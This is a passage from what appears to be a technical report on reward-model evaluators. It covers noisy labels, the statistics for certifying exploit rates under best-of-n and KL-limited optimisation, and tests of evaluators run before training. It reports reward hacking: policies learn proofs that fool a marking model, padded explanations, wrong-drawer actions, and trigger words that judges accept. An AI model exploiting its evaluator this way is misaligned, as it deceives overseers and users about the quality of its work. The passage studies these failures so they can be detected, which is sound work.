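A different theory starts from the opposite assumption, that every label helps the evaluator to judge every answer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that true quality is a weighted sum of d known features. For a proof, these might include the number of unjustified steps and whether it treats every case. The evaluator only has to learn the d weights. With M comparisons, its error shrinks in proportion to

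√(d/M)

apart from a term for the desired level of confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and an evaluator with twice as many features needs twice as many.

But this formula measures error only on the kinds of difference that appeared in the comparisons. Suppose that in every pair the mathematician compared, both proofs treated every case. The evaluator may then learn accurately how much she dislikes unjustified steps, but its weight for missing cases could be anything. To get from accurate weights to a good policy, Zhu and colleagues have to multiply the error by a coverage term, which is large when the comparisons contain little information about the features of the best answers. They prove that no method can avoid this dependence on coverage.

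They also prove that more labels may not help at all. In an example with four possible answers, a developer trains the evaluator in the standard way, by finding the weights that make the observed labels most probable, and then picks the highest-scoring answer. On average, that answer is at least 0.1 worse than the best one, for every number of comparisons above one. This can happen when one answer hardly ever appears in the comparisons. If it appears once and happens to win, the evaluator may give it the highest score, and further comparisons between the other answers do not correct the mistake.

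A cautious evaluator avoids this failure by scoring each policy with the least favourable weights that are reasonably consistent with the labels. An answer that has won one comparison then gets a low score, because the evidence for it is weak. In the same example, the shortfall of a policy trained this way shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. Zhu and colleagues note that the exact method may be impractical for neural networks, and suggest that keeping the policy close to the base policy has a similar effect.

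Real evaluators probably fall between the two theories. Unlike the evaluator in Aouad and colleagues' model, they generalise from one answer to another, but nobody can list the features they use. Zhu and colleagues' coverage term explains why the number of labels alone is not enough when an optimiser favours answers that the base policy rarely writes.

### Wrong labels

People make labelling errors, whereas a gold model can label without error by definition. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software to look for doubtful labels in five public datasets. The software flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. People labelled HH-RLHF and SHP, while a language model labelled UltraFeedback. These percentages are estimates of error, since nobody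 re-read the flagged examples. Some of the flagged labels may be correct but surprising, and others may concern two answers of almost equal quality.

Random errors make labels less informative but not useless. If a third of the labels are wrong at random, each wrong one cancels a right one, leaving a net signal one third as strong. Random scatter grows only with the square root of the number of labels, so the evaluator needs roughly nine times as many labels to learn a pattern equally well as it would if all were correct.

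Aouad and colleagues tested something similar by making the gold model's choices partly random, with more mistakes on close pairs. This changed 33.6% of the labels. Gains still grew roughly with √(log M), although the fit was slightly worse (R² between 0.947 and 0.963). Their theorem also holds under this kind of noise. The procedure ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, and as the group grows, the top-ranked answer becomes almost as good as the true best.

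Errors do more harm when they are concentrated on particular kinds of answer. Pan and colleagues show that when a fraction ρ of the labels for some kind of answer is wrong, ordinary training gives weight 1 − ρ to matching the truth and weight ρ to matching the errors. If tired readers usually prefer a confident but flawed proof to a hesitant sound one, then ρ is above one half for such pairs, so the evaluator learns the wrong preference and more labels from the same readers reinforce it.

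Pan and colleagues propose a training method that ignores a fixed share of the examples, chosen because their labels conflict with those of similar answers. It outperformed the alternatives they tested on several benchmarks. But it might also ignore the labels that identify exploits. An exploit looks like a good proof, so a mathematician's correct rejection of it conflicts with the labels of similar proofs.

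Wrong labels also harm training when there is no learned evaluator. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training on mathematics problems where rewards depended on stored answers, some of which were wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30%, and the paper found no level below which the errors were harmless.

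### How many labels developers use

Recent evaluators have learned from very different numbers of labels. *RightDiff* (2026) describes an evaluator that writes out its reasoning before choosing between two answers. Its developers collected about 109,000 comparisons from four public sources and used 50,000 for initial training and another 5,000 for reinforcement learning. The 5,000 were borderline cases, which the evaluator judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

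*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 26 million comparisons, almost 500 times as many, but people supplied only a small part of the judgement behind them. In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained an evaluator on comparisons labelled by language models, then tested it on comparisons that people had labelled under a strict protocol. They then found unlabelled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong and had language models label them, using the human decisions as examples. This stage produced about a million comparisons, and a second stage filtered tens of millions more without human involvement. The largest resulting evaluator, with 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they used.

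More informative labels can also reduce the number required. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports a method that uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction. On one benchmark, the method matched the final result of standard training with about 30% fewer comparisons. That saving is useful to a developer who pays for each label, but it is far smaller than the differences between the rows of the table above.

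Proofs are particularly expensive to label, and developers have looked for ways to use fewer experts. For Shao and colleagues, experts scored proofs drawn from a model's attempts at 17,503 competition problems. They also scored the verifier's criticisms of proofs, because a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing errors that weren't there. A second model learned from the scores given to criticisms to judge whether a criticism was justified.

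As the proofs improved, people found it harder to spot their errors, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier marks each new proof many times, and the second model reviews every criticism. If the second model upholds enough of the criticisms that came with the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If it upholds none of the criticisms, the proof gets full marks. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded. This process replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

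Such labels are useful because repeated attempts at verification find errors that a single attempt would miss. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, proofs with only that kind of error get full marks, and the next verifier learns that they are correct. Automatic labels can therefore make a verifier more consistent without helping it detect the errors it always misses, so a developer shouldn't count them as human-verified checks. *ProofVerifier* (2026) uses a large set of automatically labelled proofs but has people audit them.

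A formal proof checker can supply labels that do not depend on the verifier's judgement. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a model writes each proof twice, once in ordinary language and once in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Another model removes failures that concern only the formal syntax, and Lean's remaining results become labels for the steps of the ordinary proof. A small verifier trained on these labels judged 74.7% of steps correctly on a test set of 200 proofs, compared with 60.3% when trained on PRM800K, an established set of human step labels. The test set came from the same project, which may have favoured the new method, but the method also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. The labels are reliable only to the extent that the two versions of each proof match. If the formal version contains a correct argument that the ordinary version leaves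 out, Lean will approve it and the verifier will learn to accept the gap.

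## How many clean checks certify a low rate of exploits?

More labels make an evaluator better, but they do not show how many exploits remain. To find out, the mathematician has to read proofs that were not used in training and count the exploits among them. If she finds none, some may still exist, but the number of proofs she has read limits how common they can be, though only among proofs of the kind she sampled.

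### The rule of three

Suppose a fraction p of proofs are exploits, and she reads m proofs drawn independently. The probability that she finds no exploits is

(1 − p)^m

With p = 1% and m = 299, this probability is just under 5%. So if 1% or more of the proofs were exploits, all 299 checks would be clean at most one time in 20. After 299 clean checks, the 95% upper limit on the exploit rate is therefore 1%. "Certifying" a rate here means establishing such a limit.

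To get the limit for other values of m, set the formula equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

95% upper limit ≈ 3/m

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of more than 30 patients with no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement.

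The 5% is the chance that a system with too many exploits passes the test. The chance that a passing system has too many exploits is different, because it also depends on what share of all tested systems have too many.

If the mathematician finds one or two exploits, she can still calculate an upper limit on their rate. When exploits are rare, the number she finds roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = mp. The chance of finding at most one is then e^(−λ)(1 + λ), which falls to 5% at λ = 4.74. The chance of finding at most two falls to 5% at λ = 6.30. The upper limits are therefore about 4.7/m after one exploit and 6.3/m after two, or 1.6% and 2.1% with 299 checks. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference review for physicists, lists both values of λ and cites Clopper and Pearson's method for exact binomial limits.

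A test that allows no exploits will often fail a good system. The table shows the benefit of planning a larger test that allows one or two.

| Exploits allowed | Checks needed to certify a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

She has to choose a row before she starts. If she plans 299 checks but would extend the test to 473 after finding one exploit, a system with a true rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. The Particle Data Group warns physicists against a related mistake, looking at their data before deciding which kind of limit to report.

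### From the base policy to best-of-n

Even if all 299 proofs came from the base policy, the clean checks don't rule out a search that usually fails. Exploits could still make up almost 1% of the policy's proofs. If the marking model ranks exploits above all other proofs, best-of-100 would select an exploit 63% of the time.

To certify the selected proofs, she can use the fact that best-of-n multiplies the rate of exploits by at most n. This follows from a formula of Beirami and colleagues, which gives the exact probability that best-of-n selects a particular output when no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the share of base outputs that score no higher than this one, and G the share that score strictly lower. Best-of-n selects it when all n draws score no higher but not all of them score lower, so

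probability of selection = F^n − G^n = (F − G)(F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)G + … + G^(n−1))

The first bracket is the output's probability under the base policy. The second contains n terms, none larger than 1, so best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable. The same bound holds for any set of outputs, including the set of all exploits. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this bound to limit the damage from an imperfect evaluator.

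Only outputs at the very top of the ranking gain the full factor. With n = 100, a rare output that outscores 99% of the others becomes 37 times as common, while one that outscores 95% becomes slightly rarer.

To certify that at most a fraction δ of selected proofs are exploits, she must show that exploits make up at most δ/n of the base policy's proofs. By the rule of three, this takes about

3n/δ clean checks

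With δ = 1%, she needs 30,000 checks for n = 100 and 300,000 for n = 1,000. If she reads the selected proofs instead, she needs only 299, whatever n is.

Reading selected proofs takes fewer checks because the evaluator has already searched through the candidates. If exploits outrank everything else, a selected proof can be clean only when all 100 candidates are clean, so she learns as much from reading one selected proof as from reading all 100. If she has time for only 100 checks and all are clean, she can certify a best-of-100 exploit rate below 3% by reading selected proofs, but only below 95% by reading base proofs.

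The developer still has to generate the candidates. Making 299 selections takes 29,900 proofs when n = 100, which a model can write and mark without human help, and about 18 million when n = 60,000. If she has already certified a smaller search, she can use that result to limit the exploit rate of a larger one. A best-of-200 winner is the better of two best-of-100 winners, so it is at most twice as likely to be an exploit as a best-of-100 winner. If best-of-100 has passed with a limit of 1%, the limit for best-of-200 is therefore 2%. This method saves nothing when she has no earlier certificate. A best-of-1,000 winner is at most ten times as likely to be an exploit as a best-of-100 winner, so certifying a 1% rate for best-of-1,000 this way takes about 3,000 clean checks on best-of-100 winners and 300,000 proofs. Checking best-of-1,000 winners directly takes 299 checks and 299,000 proofs.

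A developer can also reduce the number of checks needed by changing the selection rule. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N outputs and choosing one at random from the top N/M. This makes any output at most M times as common as it was before selection, however large N is. Drawing 1,000 proofs and choosing from the top ten gives M = 100, so 30,000 base checks are enough instead of 300,000. The marking model scores the chosen proof higher than a random one about 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for best-of-1,000.

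Scoring in whole marks can have a similar effect. If 10% of the proofs of a theorem get 7 marks and best-of-n breaks ties at random, exploits are at most ten times as common among winners as among base proofs. The developer can measure that 10% without any human checks. But on a hard theorem, where perhaps one proof in 1,000 gets 7 marks, exploits can be up to 1,000 times as common among winners.

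Average accuracy gives a weaker certificate than a count of exploits. Sriraman and Block measure how often the evaluator misranks two outputs from the base model. When best-of-n selects one of the two, the evaluator can misrank them up to n times as often. An evaluator that misranks 1% of base pairs therefore has no guarantee at n = 100.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the average error under best-of-n using the mean squared error of the scores on base outputs. The average error can be as large as √(n × mean squared error). Suppose again that one proof in 100,000 is an exploit that deserves 0 and receives 7, and that all other marks are correct. At n = 1,000, this formula allows an average error of 0.7 marks, while the n-fold bound on exploits gives 0.07, which is almost exactly the actual average error.

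### Why a KL budget certifies so little

Reinforcement learning has no n, so a developer may know only the KL divergence between the trained policy and the base policy. To see how much that number can guarantee, sort all outputs into exploits and others. Let exploits make up a fraction q of the base policy's outputs and a fraction a of the trained policy's. Merging outputs into groups can never increase a KL divergence, so

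KL ≥ a log(a/q) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − q))

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two yes/no distributions. The two sides are equal if training changes how often the policy writes exploits but not the proportions within each group.

If exploits make up q = 1/100,000 of base outputs and a = 0.9 of the optimised policy's outputs, the first term is 0.9 × log 90,000, or 10.27, and the second is −0.23, for a total of 10.04 nats. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows the exploit rate to rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 90%.

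The guarantee is weak because taking logarithms shrinks enormous ratios. Exploits in this example became 90,000 times as common, but the natural logarithm of 90,000 is only 11.4. Huang and colleagues instead limit the average ratio of new to old probability, which is harder to keep low when a few ratios are enormous. If exploits rise from q to a, the average ratio over the trained policy's outputs is at least a²/q, so a is at most √(q × average ratio). For best-of-n, a formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) implies that the average ratio is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2 for large n.

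The next table compares the highest possible exploit rate under three kinds of knowledge when one in 100,000 base outputs is an exploit. Each row uses the KL divergence and average ratio of best-of-n for the n shown.

| n | KL (nats) | Optimiser known to be best-of-n | Only the average ratio known | Only the KL known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.02% | 0.9% | 20% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 37% |
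| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1% | 7% | 57% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 45% | 55% | 90% |

The exploit rate can rise a lot even under a small KL limit. Kwa and colleagues give the KL divergence needed to raise a rare output's frequency from q to α as about α log(α/q), when α is small but much larger than q. By the exact formula, raising the exploit rate from one in 100,000 outputs to one in 100 takes about 0.06 nats.

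For best-of-100, where the KL divergence is 3.6 nats, 30,000 clean checks of the base policy's outputs certify an exploit rate of at most 1%. If a developer knew only the KL divergence, the same checks would certify that rate only for a divergence of at most 0.036 nats, which is 100 times smaller. With a limit of 10 nats, the number of clean base checks needed would have more than 400 digits. In practice, the only way to certify a trained policy is to check its own outputs, and 299 clean checks are again enough for a 1% limit.

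### What can invalidate a certificate

The rule of three assumes independent draws. Suppose the marking model can be fooled on 1% of theorems, and that on those theorems every selected proof is an exploit. If the mathematician reads one proof for each of 299 theorems, she has a 5% chance of missing the problem. If she reads 30 proofs for each of ten theorems, she has a 90% chance of missing it, even though she has read one more proof in total. Her chance of catching this kind of flaw depends almost entirely on how many theorems she samples.

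The mix of theorems must also stay the same. The 1% limit applies to the average over all subjects, and the rate in any one subject could be higher. If only 30 of the 299 proofs were about geometry, the limit for geometry alone is about 10%, so the developer should not rely on the 1% figure when a user sends only geometry problems.

Checks on selected proofs apply only to the optimiser that produced them. With best-of-n, the developer has to keep the base policy, the marking model and n unchanged. In reinforcement learning, every update produces a new policy, so 299 checks on the model from step 500 don't certify the model from step 600. The developer has to freeze the model before testing it. A single set of base checks, by contrast, covers every n up to the one it was planned for. But base checks also stop applying if the developer replaces the marking model, since the new one may overrate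 proofs that the old one marked correctly.

Repeated testing weakens the guarantee too. Suppose a developer retrains the model after every failed test and tries again with 299 fresh proofs. If the exploit rate stays at 1% throughout, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is 40%.

A certificate based on KL divergence also needs a reliable estimate of that divergence, and a small sample can miss a kind of output that is still rare after becoming thousands of times as common.

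These figures assume that the mathematician judges every proof correctly. If she recognises only half of the exploits she reads, 299 clean checks certify a rate below 2% instead of 1%. Her judgement may also be less accurate on the proofs that an optimiser selects.

### Are these numbers too pessimistic?

A developer might object that 30,000 is an absurd number of checks to guard against a worst case that may never happen. The objection is partly statistical. If the mathematician began by treating every exploit rate as equally likely, her average estimate after 299 clean checks would be about 0.3%, well below the 1% limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that deliberately cautious limits can backfire in later decisions, and that analysts should start from a prior distribution that reflects what they already know.

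*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several limits makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose she reads 299 clean proofs in each of ten subjects. The limit for each subject is 1%, so the average of the ten limits is also 1%. But she has read 2,990 clean proofs in total, so the limit for an equal mix of the ten subjects is 0.1%.

An informative prior could save her a lot of reading. If earlier marking models had exploit rates of around 0.1%, a suitable prior would count for as much as 1,000 clean checks, and she could certify a 1% rate without reading anything. This is reasonable if the new system resembles the old ones, but dangerous if the new optimiser is much stronger, because the earlier rates came from searches that were too weak to find the same exploits.

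The n-fold bound is pessimistic in a different way, because it assumes that exploits outrank every good output. Tests by Gui and colleagues suggest that real reward models are often better than that. But when Huang and colleagues used a reward model to choose answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell for several base policies. They point out that a developer may have no way of knowing the n at which the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

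A cleverer selection method cannot remove the worst case either. Sriraman and Block show that, for every method that uses only samples from the base policy and their scores, there is a case in which it does about as badly as their guarantee for best-of-n allows when n is well chosen. A developer therefore needs to know something more about the evaluator to justify fewer base checks, such as the share of proofs that get full marks.

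A KL penalty can favour the worst case for KL divergence, in which the policy spends its whole budget on exploits. The policy that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). Suppose every ordinary proof scores 3 and every exploit scores 7. With β = 0.3, exploits become about 600,000 times more likely relative to ordinary proofs. If they start as one in 100,000 of the policy's outputs, they end up as 86%, at a KL divergence of 9.5 nats. When ordinary proofs differ in their scores, the policy spends some of the budget on the higher-scoring ones, and exploits gain less.

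Training may also stop before it reaches that policy, or never produce the exploit. But a run that generates 1,024 proofs per step, as Qu and colleagues' did, has a 64% chance of producing a one-in-100,000 exploit within 100 steps, even if training has not yet made the exploit more frequent.

So the objection is fair to the extent that 30,000 is a poor forecast of how many checks a typical evaluator needs. It does not apply to the 299 checks on optimised outputs, because that number does not depend on how much the optimiser multiplies exploits. But a developer deciding whether to begin a training run does not have those outputs yet.

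## What can be tested before the optimiser runs?

Before training starts, a developer can score the base policy's outputs with the evaluator and ask people to check some of them. From a few hundred checks, the developer can learn little about how often the trained policy will produce exploits, but can predict which of the base policy's existing failures training will make more common. That prediction requires far fewer checks than a certificate does.

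### A failure that average accuracy hides

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using rewards from a visual evaluator called Robometer. Training made the robot open the right drawer more often, but also the wrong one. Robometer had looked reliable before training. On 512 attempts by the initial policy, the researchers measured an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.850. AUROC is the probability that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5.

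Those attempts included 424 failures. In 72 of them the robot opened the upper drawer, and in most of the other 352 it made little progress. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 for successes against the 352, but only 0.539 for successes against the 72. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

The obvious failures were about five times as common, so they hid the problem.

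### The tilt rule

To explain what training did, Luo and colleagues start from the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, which multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). When β is large, optimisation is weak and e^(score/β) is close to 1 + score/β. The frequency of any kind of outcome then changes by a factor of about

1 + (average score of that outcome − average score of all outcomes)/β

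Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average for the outcomes it can replace (the tilt rule). In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer attempt can replace any other attempt. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts. With β = 10, successes become 3.2% more common, wrong-drawer attempts 2.9% more common, and obvious failures rarer. Wrong-drawer attempts increase even though successes score slightly higher, because both score far above the average for all attempts.

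Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In one version of the experiment, the policy generated its movements from random noise and could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns. With one training algorithm, it settled on the patterns that scored highest. It then mostly tried the wrong drawer, and the success rate fell in both runs.

Sometimes only some of the possible outcomes compete with each other. In a second task, the robot had to place a red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks took the place of right ones, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only when the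 wrong cube stood in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% with the wrong cube there, and fell from 18% to zero in the other two arrangements they tried.

They turned the rule into a test with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the evaluator.
4. Reject the evaluator if wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

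The test used between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, while a single training run used 5,040. Its prediction was correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The table lists the seven studies for which they report both average scores.

| Task and evaluator | Average score, wrong object | Average score, competing attempts | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
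|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, different initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, corrected Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, corrected Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

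The corrected evaluator uses Robometer to score altered images of each attempt, in which the simulator has put every object that the instruction does not mention back where it started, so opening the wrong drawer earns nothing. In the drawer task, this reward increased wrong-drawer attempts no more than a reward based on the simulator's record of success did. Optimising more gently against the original evaluator only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer attempts. However, the correction needs a simulator, and there is no equivalent for an essay or a proof.

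The nine correct predictions are limited evidence, since the studies cover only two tasks and four of them start from the same drawer policy. The test also predicts only the direction of change, not its size. A gap of 0.29 in average score preceded a rise of 11 points in the drawer task, while a gap of 0.12 preceded a rise of 49 points in stacking. Luo and colleagues also point out that training can create behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

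The mathematician could use the same test on proofs. Suppose she suspects that the marking model overrates proofs that treat only a special case. She can compare their average mark with the average for all proofs, which needs no reading because the marking model has already scored them. If marks within this group have a standard deviation of 2, about 16 examples give the group's average to within one mark. If 14% of the base policy's proofs have the fault, she finds 16 examples in about 115 readings. If 1% do, she needs about 1,600. The test is therefore practical for common failures that somebody has thought to name, but useless for an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 proofs.

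### When errors only slow learning

The tilt rule also helps with a dispute about how accurate an evaluator has to be. Suppose the marking model simply passes or fails each proof. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of sound proofs it passes, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of unsound ones. These are also the average scores of the two groups, so unsound proofs become rarer whenever

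J = TPR − FPR

is positive. Statisticians call J Youden's index.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same condition for GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each reward with the average for attempts at the same problem and divides by σ, the standard deviation of those rewards. After this scaling, right attempts earn J/σ more than wrong ones on average. If p is the share of attempts that are wrong and η is the learning rate, p changes at the rate

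−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Random errors reduce J and so slow learning. But as long as J is positive and there is no KL penalty, p keeps falling towards zero. When J is negative, p rises towards one.

The researchers tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. They used unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, to judge whether each program was correct, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

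| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up.

Rad and colleagues conclude from the two rows with J = 0.3 that false positives are more dangerous than false negatives. Their equation supports this only when most attempts are wrong. On a problem where 87% of attempts fail, σ is 0.19 in the row with false negatives and 0.44 in the row with false positives, so learning is 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives. When more than half the attempts are right, learning is faster with the false positives. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment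 on school mathematics in which random false negatives did more damage. This would fit the equation if the model already solved most of the problems.

Showing that J is positive takes few checks. Suppose the mathematician reads 50 sound and 50 unsound proofs, and the marking model passes 40 of the sound ones and 15 of the unsound ones. Then the estimate of J is 0.5, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.17. On hard theorems, she may have to read several hundred proofs to find 50 sound ones.

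### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

Exploits can spread even when J is high, because J averages over all unsound proofs. Suppose 20% of proofs are sound, and the marking model passes 90% of them. Another 79% are unsound in ordinary ways, and the model passes 10% of those. The remaining 1% are exploits, which always pass. J is then 0.79, and the average pass rate is 27%. By the tilt rule, the exploits' share grows faster than that of any other kind of proof, including the sound ones, because exploits have the highest pass rate.

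An evaluator's error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is right. It is systematic if it also depends on something else about the answer, such as a particular word, which the policy may learn to produce. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of evaluator errors and concluded that this distinction explains most of the disagreement.

Studies that found evaluator errors tolerable mostly used random errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 5% to 76%. When the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, the model still reached 72%. In another study, reversing up to 15% of rewards for whole groups of attempts lowered the score by at most two points.

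But both of these studies also found that random errors can do serious harm. In the study that had reversed rewards by question, a Llama model collapsed at a 30% error rate, although J was still 0.4. In the study that had reversed rewards for whole groups, reversing just 10% of individual rewards instead lowered scores by three to five points. A third study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, measured losses of 0.2 to 31 points from random errors, depending on the model. Under a KL penalty, the share of wrong answers settles at a level that depends on J instead of falling to zero, so more training may not make up the loss.

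*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports damage from a different kind of error. The wrong stored answers were the model's own mistakes, so the rewards reinforced errors it already tended to make.

Errors that the policy can trigger at will are the most harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When it was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy stalled at 64%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. The drop in accuracy depended on the extra reward the trigger earned multiplied by how often the model used it at the start of training. A developer who knows the trigger can estimate both quantities before training.

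Real evaluators also make systematic errors that training does not amplify. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that accept some wrong programs, using three model families. The share of reward going to wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any family, as the theory predicts for positive J, though in two it did not shrink either. Almost half of this reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that, for tests of this kind, auditing 16 programs per task before training predicts where the bad rewards will occur, and that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of them.

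Even an accurate measurement before training may not be enough to predict what a particular run will do. In one experiment in the review, a policy was trained against the same judge ten times with only the random seed changed, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly into writing empty answers. Evaluators can also become less accurate as outputs improve. In an experiment without reinforcement learning, a verifier caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

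### Testing with deliberately faulty outputs

If the base policy never produces a failure, the developer can construct it. For example, the developer knows that an empty proof is wrong without having anyone check it. Gupta and Joshi report that answers consisting of a single symbol, or of an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", fooled Llama-3-70B as a judge 81% of the time on average and GPT-o1 6% of the time. In one training run against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

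Arunkumar and colleagues made this approach systematic. In their experiments, a language model explains why an automatic gate allowed or blocked a request. The gate follows written rules about ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features caused each decision and how accurate each explanation is.

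They then built evaluators with known defects. One rewarded any explanation whose cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. An explanation that cites every feature always meets this standard, even if most of them are irrelevant. A second checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision, and a third misread each feature with 15% probability.

Before training began, each evaluator was tested on 60 requests. For each request, a program wrote explanations of known quality, including accurate ones, incomplete ones and ones padded with irrelevant features. The main measurement was selection error, the probability that the evaluator scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. Another measurement was the signed gap, the evaluator's average score minus the true average. A positive gap means the evaluator's scores are too high on average.

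Training then started from a model whose explanations had a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from different random seeds.

| Defect in the evaluator | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Ignores irrelevant features (rewards completeness) | 0.132 | 0.692 |
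| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Ignores irrelevant features (rewards sufficiency) | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Looks only at the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The researchers found that under the two evaluators that ignored irrelevant features, the policy learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, a typical explanation cited eight features when three were enough. Under the evaluator that looked only at the decision, almost every attempt soon earned full reward. The policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps because the rewards did not distinguish one attempt from another. Random misreading diluted the signal and left the policy worse than it started. Defects that hardly changed the ranking did little or no harm.

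Selection error alone does not distinguish these patterns. Random misreading and the completeness reward have almost the same selection error and led to similar losses. But the evaluator that misread at random was pessimistic, and its low scores would warn a developer. The evaluator that rewarded completeness was optimistic and gave near-perfect scores while the explanations got worse.

The researchers informally expected the policy to exploit a language model acting as judge, because the judge scored explanations too high at the start of training. The audit contradicted this expectation: the judge's selection error was only 0.09, and it was slightly pessimistic. Training against the judge produced a true score of 0.865, about as good as training against the exact evaluator.

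In the first set of experiments, the loss compared with exact rewards followed a simple formula:

loss ≈ k × selection error × share of training steps that taught something

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the constant k after their original runs and got 1.81 for optimistic evaluators and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. They then repeated the work with different software, models and numerical precision. The patterns recurred, and optimistic evaluators again did more damage for the same selection error, but the size of the damage changed. The evaluator that rewarded sufficiency caused a loss of 0.218 in the original experiments. In ten new runs the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, and in three of these it was within two standard errors of zero. The constants fell to 0.57 for optimistic evaluators and 0.18 for pessimistic ones.

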